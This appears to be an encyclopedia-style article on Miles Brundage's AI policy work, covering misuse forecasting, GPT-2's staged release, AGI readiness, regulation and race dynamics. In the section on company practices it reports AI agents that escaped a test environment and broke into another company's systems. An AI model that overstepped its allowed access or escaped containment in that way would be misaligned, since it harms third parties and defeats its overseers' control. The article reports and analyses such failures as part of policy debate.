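# Miles Brundage on AGI readiness, verifiable claims and the AI race

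## Brundage's career and his early work on AI misuse and model release

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who studies how governments, companies and the public should steer the development of artificial intelligence. He spent six years at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and now runs a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of the leading AI companies. He has argued that no company or government is ready for the systems developers are trying to build, that competition pushes those developers to cut corners on safety, and that outsiders should be able to check what developers claim.

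A few terms recur throughout his work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, though a 2026 paper on auditing that Brundage co-wrote includes any system no more than a year behind the state of the art. Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. They can be stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model, which the developer cannot take back.

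Brundage worked in energy policy before moving to AI. On his website he lists two years at the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a US Department of Energy agency that funds risky energy research, and then a research fellowship at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2016 to 2018. He joined OpenAI in 2018 and finished a doctorate at Arizona State University the following year, with a dissertation on the responsible governance of AI. At OpenAI he led the Policy Research team and later the AGI Readiness team. According to his author biography at AI Frontiers, *Miles Brundage*, his last post there was Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, and he left in October 2024. His nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), publicly launched in January 2026, as Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls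 for independent safety audits* (2026).

### An early doubt about ethical machines

In 2014, five years before finishing his doctorate, Brundage published *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*. The paper critiqued the idea, put forward by many authors, that building moral rules or moral reasoning into intelligent systems would lead to good outcomes. Brundage granted that this might make ethical behavior more likely in some situations, but argued that it could not guarantee such behavior because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world.

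There is no agreed and consistent set of ethical rules to install in an agent. People disagree about principles, and principles that sound right in general conflict in particular cases. An agent with finite time and processing power also cannot work out every consequence of every possible action, so it has to take shortcuts, some of which will fail. A rule that works in the cases its designers imagined will eventually meet one they did not anticipate.

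The last step of Brundage's argument, and the most important for what came afterwards, was that machine ethics would be insufficient for good social outcomes even if engineers solved all of these problems. Somebody else could still build a machine without the rules, and people and institutions would still decide who owns the machines and what they are for. Because Brundage claimed only that machine ethics is insufficient, his argument is compatible with the view of Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, who saw good prima facie reasons to pursue the field while cataloguing its dangers in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*.

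### The Malicious Use report

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) tried to work out what hostile users would do with AI. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and has 26 authors, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who were then at OpenAI and later helped found its rival Anthropic. It covers only deliberate harm, and only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. It excludes accidents and the danger of a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing developers, though Brundage and his colleagues called that danger real and urgent.

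*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* uses properties of AI to predict how threats will change. A trained system can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and anyone with enough computing power can run many copies of it, which expands existing threats. The paper's recurring example is spear phishing, in which an attacker studies a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. It works better than generic phishing, but the research takes skilled labor, so attackers have had to choose between quality and volume. Automating the research and writing would largely remove that tradeoff.

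AI also introduces new threats. Some involve tasks people couldn't do unaided, such as imitating a stranger's voice convincingly or steering every drone in a swarm. Others exploit weaknesses specific to AI. For example, changing a few pixels in an image of a stop sign may cause a self-driving car to read it as something else. Finally, Brundage and his coauthors expected typical attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

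"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" sorted the consequences of misuse into digital security (hacking and fraud), physical security (attacks with drones, robots or hijacked vehicles) and political security (mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and fabricated video). Deepfakes, videos with swapped faces, began to spread online while it was being written.

One of the report's invented scenarios concerns fuzzing, a technique that finds flaws in software by feeding it many varied inputs. Neural networks make fuzzing much better, and at first large corporations and parts of Western governments use it to harden their systems. After a year or two, organized criminals adopt the same methods and release ransomware called WannaLaugh, which they keep updating with newly found exploits. Up-to-date computers mostly resist it, but older phones, laptops and household devices don't, and tens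 of millions of people pay 300 euros each to get their data back. Operating-system and browser updates that seek out infected machines end the epidemic but wreck millions of devices. The scenario illustrates a point made throughout the report, that the same tool can serve both attackers and defenders, and that the people least able to update their equipment suffer for the delay.

The authors made four general recommendations:

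- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on preventing misuse.
- AI researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they study, and warn those affected when they foresee harm.
- The field should borrow practices from areas with longer experience of such problems, above all computer security, where "red teams" attack their own organization's systems to find the holes.
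- More kinds of people should take part in the discussion, from civil society to national security experts.

These proposals are mild compared with one of the report's research priorities, in which Brundage and his co-authors asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication. They raised the options of assessing risks before publication, sharing work only with trusted organizations, and "central access", under which customers use a model on the provider's computers and never receive its technical details. They also acknowledged that openness lets researchers build on one another's work, and warned that a company could cite misuse as an excuse for secrecy when its real motive was competition.

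In 2018 the authors expected automated hacking to improve quickly and, perhaps only after some time, to outdo people. They knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, and the winning system in a 2016 US government contest for automated hacking had fared poorly against human experts. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated corporate network without human help in every completed run. The institute's staff had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The 2018 argument relied on this kind of collapse in the price of skilled labor.

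The result confirms the direction of the forecast but is weaker evidence about its timing, because it came nearly nine years after a report that had a five-year horizon and gave no rates or dates that could have proved it wrong. It also does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more, which the report had left open. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and, as Thesis9 noted, no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still concluded that organizations should reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

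### The staged release of GPT-2

A year after the Malicious Use report raised the question of openness, OpenAI had to answer it for its own model, GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released the model's four sizes, measured by their number of parameters, or weights. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It held back the rest for fear that people would use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. In May it released the 355-million-parameter model and a collection of text from all four sizes, so that others could practice telling machine writing from human writing. It released the 774-million-parameter model in August and the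 full version, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

This approach, called staged release, means publishing smaller versions of a model first while watching for misuse. It relies on capability growing with size, so that a developer can learn from a weaker model before releasing a stronger one. The time between releases also lets other people prepare. OpenAI used it to make agreements with four research groups, some of which got early access to the larger models. A team at Cornell University studied how readily people fall for machine-written disinformation, and a center at the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use the model. Groups at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin worked on bias and on detection.

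OpenAI's staff meanwhile monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 and a handful of explicit plans, but no direct misuse. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and the discussion, which the authors attributed to press attention, had declined by mid-May. By November, staff had seen some discussion of spam and phishing, but no code or documentation that would enable either.

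How reassuring this is depends on which groups the monitoring could detect. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential abusers into people with little skill, people able to build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and well-funded groups with long-term aims, including state-sponsored groups. Forum monitoring picks up a good deal about the first two. The third has the most means to misuse a model and leaves the fewest traces, and they said they could not rule out misuse there. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

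Secrecy was also becoming less effective. OpenAI had described its method, and students working independently set about reproducing it. A student at the Technical University of Munich decided against publishing after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. The authors concluded that motivated people could replicate the results whether or not OpenAI released anything, so a staged release could provide little more than months of delay.

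Many researchers thought even a delay of months was unjustified. As Nolan recounted in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025), critics, many of them academics, called the warnings overblown or disingenuous, and some suspected a publicity stunt, since calling a model too dangerous to release attracts press coverage. One AI publication printed an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model. The letter reflected a worry about open science, because scholars who cannot obtain a model cannot test its developer's claims about it, including the claim that it is dangerous. *Malicious Use* had anticipated the suspicion when it warned against using concerns about misuse as a cover for commercial secrecy, and outsiders in 2019 had no good way to tell whether OpenAI was acting out of caution or commercial interest.

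*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, proposed adding independent audits to staged release. A neutral board would choose who gets early access, so that testers need not fear losing it if they report something unflattering. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a more basic weakness of staged release, which is that model weights can leak. In 2022 the company Stability AI began by offering its image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own servers, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Jack Clark, a co-author of the GPT-2 report, looked back on the decision to stage that model's release in an essay that Willison discussed in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). Clark argued that one can be right about where a technology is heading and still be badly wrong about when it will get there. Willison added that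 by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

OpenAI did not release the weights of its next large language model, GPT-3, but sold access to it, much like the "central access" idea of 2018. In 2022 Brundage co-wrote a hazard analysis that set out a way to identify the technical, social, political and economic harms that code-writing models might cause, and to measure what such models could do as their instructions grew more complex. In a post that year on lessons about safety and misuse, he and colleagues reported that they had feared disinformation campaigns most, but that real abuse of GPT-3 often took other forms, such as spam for dubious medical products.

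### The 2025 quarrel over what GPT-2 had shown

In March 2025 OpenAI gave its own account of the episode in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which contrasts two views of progress. In the "discontinuous" view, AGI arrives in a sudden jump, and developers can only rehearse for it by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it had handled GPT-2 this way. It now held the "continuous" view, in which each system is a modest step beyond the last and developers make the next one safe by releasing the current one and learning from its use, an approach OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The passage seems to have been edited, because thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quoted a version in which the caution was "disproportionate".

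Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, praised most of the post but objected to its account of the history. He wrote on X that GPT-2's release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said none of the caution had rested on a belief in sudden jumps. The 2019 report gives him some support. Its reasons for holding back the larger models are fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, and someone who expected gradual progress could worry about all three.

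Brundage was more troubled by how the company might use the story. If GPT-2 is treated as an example of needless worry, release becomes the default and people with concerns have to make their case. Nolan quotes him describing a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them", which he called very dangerous for advanced systems. He would place more of the burden on the developer. In his view, a plausible danger is reason enough to release a model in stages, and developers should learn something from each stage before starting the next. He did not say how plausible the danger must be, or what finding would justify going ahead.

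OpenAI never stated the standard Brundage attributed to it. In the same post, the company wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize, and that it may limit a model to trusted users if the model's risks become unacceptable relative to its benefits. Brundage was inferring a tendency from one historical passage, which he acknowledged by writing "it feels as if." Still, the inference in that passage is weak, because for most of 2019 the public had only the smaller versions of GPT-2, and so the lack of visible misuse cannot show that withholding the largest one was unnecessary.

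Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, described a separate problem to Nolan. Learning by release works best when releases are frequent and each differs little from the one before, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little. The problem is greatest with open weights, because a company can correct or withdraw a model on its own servers but not copies that others have downloaded. OpenAI's post says that a decision to share weights should take account of how a malicious party might modify the model. Within weeks, the company's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced plans for a "very capable" open language model, its first since GPT-2 (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

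## AGI readiness: why Brundage says no one is prepared

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 and explained his decision in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. His job had been to advise the company's executives and board on AGI readiness, meaning how ready a company or society is to handle AGI in its safety practices, security, rules and institutions. He called it essentially his dream job. But OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its publications, that he could no longer write on all the subjects he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable for a company and had helped write OpenAI's own, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much".

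He also wanted to be less biased, and for others to see him that way, since people are right to question policy ideas from a company with money at stake. He had already told OpenAI's leaders where he thought the company fell short, and he believed he could do more about the rest of the world's readiness from outside.

Fortune (2024) linked the complaint about publishing to an earlier episode in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticized a board member for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly faulted the company. Brundage gave no example of a paper OpenAI had blocked, so it is hard to judge how strict the limits on him were. He still encouraged most people to work there. OpenAI offered to fund his next project and give it early access to models, without asking to review the project's publications, but he had not decided whether to accept.

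OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team at the same time. Its economists moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The other members joined various teams, and some projects went to a new Mission Alignment team, so the work may have continued, though divided among teams.

### Ready now and ready in time

In the same post, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. The claim describes October 2024, when nobody had built AGI. A company that lacked safeguards then could still have them by the time AGI arrived, so Brundage treated being on track to be ready as a separate question, which he left open. He wrote that the answer depended on how safety and security culture developed inside companies, how regulation changed their incentives, how capabilities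 grew and how difficult safety proved to be. He thought the gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

Brundage was also uneasy with the term AGI because it suggests that a system either is AGI or is not. He used "readiness" to mean the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, securely and beneficially. By that definition, readiness has to keep rising as AI improves.

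*Scoring Humanity's Progress on AI Governance* (2023), which Brundage wrote while still at OpenAI, had come closer to judging whether the world was on track. He graded six ingredients of success by assuming that AGI or superintelligence would arrive in the 2020s and estimating how each effort would look in hindsight if current trends continued.

| Ingredient | What it requires | Grade |
|---|---|---|
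| Shared understanding | Broad agreement on AI's benefits and dangers, so that rivals see reasons to cooperate | B- |
| Regulatory infrastructure | Reporting and licensing rules, outside audits, incident reports, liability insurance | C+ |
| Technical tooling | Research on making models safe and on testing them for dangerous abilities | C- |
| Legitimate decisions | Public influence over choices that companies now make privately | D+ |
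| Differential development | Building defenses, such as better cybersecurity, ahead of the threats | D+ |
| Societal resilience | Ways to tell people and real footage from fakes, stronger safety nets, worldwide sharing of AI's economic gains | F |

The last row makes readiness much broader than safety, since a society could avoid every AI accident and still be unready by Brundage's standard if a few owners kept the proceeds. In 2024 he wrote that within years AI could produce enough growth for people to retire early and live well, if governments spread the gains. He worried that before then it might take work from people who badly want it. He also foresaw a division into "cognitive haves and have-nots", as companies charged more for models that spend longer computing an answer.

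Brundage admitted that he could not show the six ingredients were jointly sufficient, and he set no level at which a government or company would pass. The standard is so broad that almost any society would count as unready for a large economic change. The claim that nobody is ready is therefore easy to accept but not very informative, and it is less useful for policy than an estimate of how much time remains.

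### The argument for acting within months

Brundage addressed that question in *Time's Up for AI Policy*, published in December 2024 on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model. His argument has four steps:

1. AI that exceeds human performance in nearly every cognitive domain is almost certain to arrive within a few years.
2. The evidence for this is public. Employees of AI companies have no secret insight that explains their confidence.
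3. Governments are barely preparing, and choices due in the next few months, by a new US administration and Congress and by the EU and Britain, will shape how they govern such systems.
4. Anyone who can improve those choices should therefore do so now, and not plan to have an influence several years later.

Brundage supported the first step by explaining how AI had got this far. Developers build a large neural network and adjust its settings a little each time it gets something right or wrong. A language model first learns to imitate text from the internet, which teaches it grammar, facts and some reasoning, and then gets feedback on how well it does real tasks. Brundage argued that, with enough trial and error, AI can outperform people at any well-defined task. He expected further gains from larger data centers, much heavier use of trial-and-error training, agents that operate computers,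 and AI that helps with AI research. He thought developers would run short of ideas, chips or energy only if there were a war over AI, or a catastrophe followed by a government crackdown.

Brundage conceded that the argument was not airtight. Its weakest point is the phrase "well-defined". A program either passes its tests or fails, so a developer can run millions of attempts and reward the ones that work. Nobody can score a novel or a business strategy that way, and most jobs mix both kinds of task. Superhuman coding would make the first step more plausible, but it would not show that it holds in nearly every domain.

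The second step is also weaker than it looks. Brundage said that the evidence was all public, but he then noted that the companies' chief executives expected the same pace of progress and asked readers to trust him that this was not hype, which those outside the industry cannot check.

Brundage once told effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, that forecasting AI was not necessarily the best use of their time, because many of the right policies are the same on any timeline. By October 2024 he had changed his mind. He now thought that most policymakers will not act unless a problem seems urgent, and he pointed to the many warnings about pandemics that went unheeded before COVID. This reason for forecasting has more to do with persuading policymakers than with choosing policies. A rule worth having whether AGI takes three years or fifteen is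 not a mistake if AGI arrives late, but people who argued for it by predicting three years may lose credibility.

### Brundage's record as a forecaster

Brundage has published forecasts specific enough to be proven wrong. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he scored his predictions from a year earlier, which were mostly about how well AI would play games. Seven of the 11 he counted came true. His Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability he gave and the outcome, was 0.22. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. He called the result slightly better than chance.

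In all four misses, he predicted faster progress than occurred. He had expected AI to master the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, researchers to essentially solve speech recognition, someone to achieve an impressive result in transferring skills between tasks, and deep learning to power one of the top three programs in a StarCraft tournament. Three of his successes, on Atari games, depended on a system that used far more computing power than earlier ones. He concluded that he forecast well when he extended a measured trend, and badly when he relied on a few optimistic experts or on a field's "hotness". The 2024 argument draws on measured trends but also on the confidence of company insiders, which is the kind of evidence he had learned to distrust.

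A small set of forecasts from 2017 says little about his judgment seven years later. A better test is a bet he made in December 2024 with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about generative AI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set ten tasks:

- **Tasks for an ordinary adult:** follow a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write short biographies without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
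- **Tasks for an expert:** write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
- **Tasks at the limit of human ability:** write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays, make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, and translate published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, using roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A panel of judges will decide, and may count a task as feasible even if nobody has tried it. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Brundage's side of the bet would make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning, but both men promised to donate their sums whatever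 happens, so the result affects only who picks the charity. In early 2025, forecasters answering *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the prediction site Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance.

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus argued that neural networks need enormous amounts of data, cope poorly with situations unlike their training examples, and give answers that nobody can fully trust. A larger network trained on more text makes fewer of these errors but has no mechanism that rules them out, so he favors combining networks with explicit rules and symbols. His February 2025 essay for Fortune has the phrase "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI" in its title. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the bet's tasks by the end of 2025.

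Progress since then partly supports both Brundage and Marcus. By late 2026 AI systems were solving well-known open problems in mathematics and writing some of the proofs in a form a computer can check, which is close to what the last task requires. Coding agents often finished jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, although the bet requires long programs with no bugs. Much of this progress came from trial-and-error training on problems with checkable answers, as Brundage had predicted. That also fits Marcus's view that imitating more text would not be enough, and it does not resolve his doubts about work that is harder to check.

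The threshold makes that last point decisive. If AI can do all six ordinary and expert tasks and also translate the proofs, Brundage has seven and still needs AI to produce a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay or a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery with little or no human involvement. Mathematics is the most likely route, and the judges may have to decide whether proving a famous theorem counts as a paradigm-shifting scientific discovery.

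Other forecasters have moved closer to Brundage's view. The AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI development, shortened its timelines in 2026, but the forecast it moved up from late 2029 is for AI that automates coding, a narrower achievement than exceeding people at nearly everything. Two years after Brundage wrote of the "next few years", his first premise looks stronger for mathematics and software but remains unproven for other cognitive work.

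### What was due by the end of 2025

Brundage wanted four changes by the end of 2025, "if not earlier": comprehensive AI regulation in the US, far more AI expertise in government, much better safety culture and processes at companies, and significant progress in international talks on military AI.

The deadline passed without a comprehensive federal law. California had enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report certain safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it the first state bill on such risks to become law and said the federal government had largely declined to act. New York then adopted its own law, the RAISE Act, and the Illinois legislature passed a bill in 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported three major proposals in Congress by early December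 2026, none of which had become law.

**Government expertise.** Brundage wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of AI chips. In 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It had no basis in statute, and one supporter of lighter regulation suggested that Congress provide one, according to R Street's *US Senate committee pitches AI law moratorium linked to state broadband funding*. Attitudes shifted in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. President Trump signed an executive order that signaled more oversight of the most powerful models, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Brundage also asked for more AI engineers with security clearances, but he didn't say how many, so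 there is no target to measure progress against.

**Company practices.** In January 2026 Brundage still said that AI companies "kind of write their own rules", as quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. In one, agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute. These were failures of the processes Brundage had wanted companies to improve before the end of 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, reported a similar failure.

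**Military AI.** Brundage did not say what would count as significant progress. The US and China declined to sign the joint declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026.

One of his smaller requests, that the EU design its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI well, fared better. In January 2025 he judged that large companies could mostly comply with the strictest requirements of a draft. That September the AI Futures Project called the finished code "surprisingly thoughtful" and said Europe had improved the world's readiness for AGI, though only the US could make the world ready.

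Brundage was also concerned about the governance of OpenAI, which a nonprofit had controlled since its founding. In December 2024 the company proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh social goals alongside profit. Brundage saw "red flags", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He feared that the nonprofit would be well funded but busy with charity, while the business became a "normal company". He wanted the original mission to guide product decisions, including pricing and safety measures.

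OpenAI completed a revised plan in October 2025 that keeps the nonprofit in control, as Lima-Strong reported in *5 Policy Questions Prompted by OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware had obtained 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders in decisions about safety and security, and the nonprofit can block a model's release. The campaign group still considered the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. The concessions address much of Brundage's worry about safety, but the requirement to put the mission first does not apply to prices because it covers only safety and security.

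### What the law should require

Brundage's views on legislation go back at least to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which he co-wrote with Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and others. They identified three difficulties: dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and capabilities spread quickly to other people. They proposed that governments help set safety standards, require developers to register and report so that regulators can see what they are doing, and enforce compliance, possibly through licenses. Under the first standards, developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, base the release decision on the findings, and keep monitoring the model afterwards.

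SB 53 requires some of the reporting but little of the rest. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could comply by announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks, and could drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The advocacy group preferred the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed, which would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, July 2025). A year later, IAPP described the New York law, like California's, as a transparency law.

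Brundage discussed the weaknesses of both laws with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in an April 2026 podcast, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*. In a May 2025 post, he had urged policymakers to pay more attention to a company's overall safety and security practices, not just the properties of individual systems. Publication alone cannot meet that goal. Brundage and many co-authors wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate.

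Critics of these laws fear that legislators will set standards before anyone knows what the right ones are. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that many questions about AI are unanswered and not all of them need answers now. He would take small steps and rely on the common law, which lets people sue over harm they suffer. In Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* he attributed many of the more than 1,000 state bills introduced in one year to an urge "to do something about AI", and argued that laws should instead solve specific problems.

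SB 53 shows how a standard can go wrong. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and reserves its heavier duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* reports that some observers worry companies will deliberately stay just below these thresholds. Companies complained of needless paperwork and exposed trade secrets, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. OpenAI warned of a "CEQA of AI innovation", a phrase Albergotti discussed in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (2025). CEQA is a 1970 California environmental law that many people blame for slowing housing construction.

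Brundage accepts part of this. In 2024 he wrote that many AI policy ideas were bad or too vague to judge, and he was interested in what governments could do under existing laws. But he thought some steps were already clear enough to take, and in *Time's Up for AI Policy* he argued that governments should not wait for thousands more studies and expert panels before taking them. He also argued that commercial incentives are least reliable for risks that are new, diffuse, or unlikely but enormous. Lawsuits are also limited for such risks, because they come after the harm and no company could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe. LawAI has published a sharper reply to critics who agree that AI could kill thousands or millions of people and that targeted rules are necessary, but oppose each actual bill.

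The critics' argument is stronger against detailed technical thresholds than against requiring companies to assess risks, report incidents and follow their own published plans, because those duties leave room for methods to change. The argument also supports letting several states try different rules, which many opponents of state laws wanted to prevent. R Street's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that supporters of a federal ban on such laws argued that a patchwork would burden companies operating across the country. The House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban in May 2025. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* reports that the Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. There was no federal law to replace state rules, so the ban would have blocked the only binding US measures aimed at the dangers Brundage described.

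The dispute returned in 2026 with bipartisan draft federal legislation that includes regular outside audits. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety. But he thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override too many state laws.

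## The AI race: why rivals cut corners, and the case of the United States and China

Brundage's case for regulation rests partly on an argument he made years earlier with two colleagues at OpenAI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) asked whether a company that wants to be careful can do so and still compete when its rivals may not be careful. Being careful means testing a system, studying its likely effects on society, and being willing to delay or abandon it. This takes time and money the company could spend on getting to market sooner.

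In most industries, customers pay more for safe products, courts make companies compensate people they injure, and regulators set minimum standards. Askell and colleagues expected each of these pressures to be weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex neural network, and its developer may not be able to either, so even a well-meaning company may be overconfident and spend too little on safety. Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. If a court buys a biased tool for deciding who stays in jail before trial, the defendants are harmed. Lawsuits work badly when harm is spread so thinly across society that no single company can be held responsible. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge to write good rules, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another.

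Competition makes the problem worse. If the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first, a company that cuts its safety testing improves its chances and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. They all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier systems. This is a collective action problem, in which each party gains by acting alone but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A price war has the same structure but benefits customers, whereas a race to the bottom on safety harms the public as well as the companies.

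The argument assumes that being first is very valuable. The authors conceded that this may be false, since a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They described their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a prediction.

### When trust matters

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful. Each cell shows A's payoff, then B's.

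| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by cutting corners and only 3 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 2 by doing the same and only 1 by being careful. So A does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cut corners and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had been careful. Trust would not help, because A would cut corners even if it were certain that B would be careful.

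Suppose that fines or angry customers reduce the payoff for being the only one to cut corners from 4 to 2.5. If A expects B to be careful, A should be careful too, because 3 is more than 2.5. If A expects B to cut corners, A should still cut corners, because 2 is more than 1.

If *p* is the probability that B will be careful, A can expect 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from being careful and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from cutting corners. A therefore does better by being careful only when *p* is above two-thirds.

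Askell and colleagues used a general version of this comparison to derive five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the other four are changes to the payoffs. In the example with 2.5, making any one of these four changes by half a point lowers the confidence A needs from two-thirds to one-half.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each side is more confident that the other will be careful | *p* rises |
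| Shared upside | Both gain more if both are careful | 3 becomes 3.5 |
| Low exposure | A careful developer loses less if its rival cuts corners | 1 becomes 1.5 |
| Low advantage | A developer gains less by being the only one to cut corners | 2.5 becomes 2 |
| Shared downside | Both do worse if both cut corners | 2 becomes 1.5 |

Real companies can be more or less careful, may cut corners without realizing it, and often can't tell what their rivals are doing. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can punish the other later. The authors noted that very fast progress would weaken this effect, because a company that got far enough ahead would have little reason to fear retaliation.

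They proposed four strategies:

- Correct false beliefs about AI development, such as the idea that safety risks can be ignored or that rivals' interests conflict more than they do.
- Work together on shared research problems, such as safety methods and defenses against fabricated media, within the limits of antitrust law.
- Open more of AI development to outside scrutiny, a step at a time, so that neither side risks much at any stage. Audits are one way to do this.
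- Reward high safety standards and penalize low ones, through reputation, money, law, or benefits such as early access to new computing hardware.

Companies in other industries have tried policing themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compared Responsible Care, a program run by the US chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose members inspect one another's plants. Most observers consider the nuclear institute more successful, possibly because it works with a government regulator that can impose real penalties. If that is the reason, AI companies may need a government to help enforce any agreement they make.

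The paper does not measure how much safety work AI companies give up under pressure. Better evidence that the pressure exists came in July 2026, when 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They are well placed to know, though the statement does not show which safeguards anyone dropped as a result.

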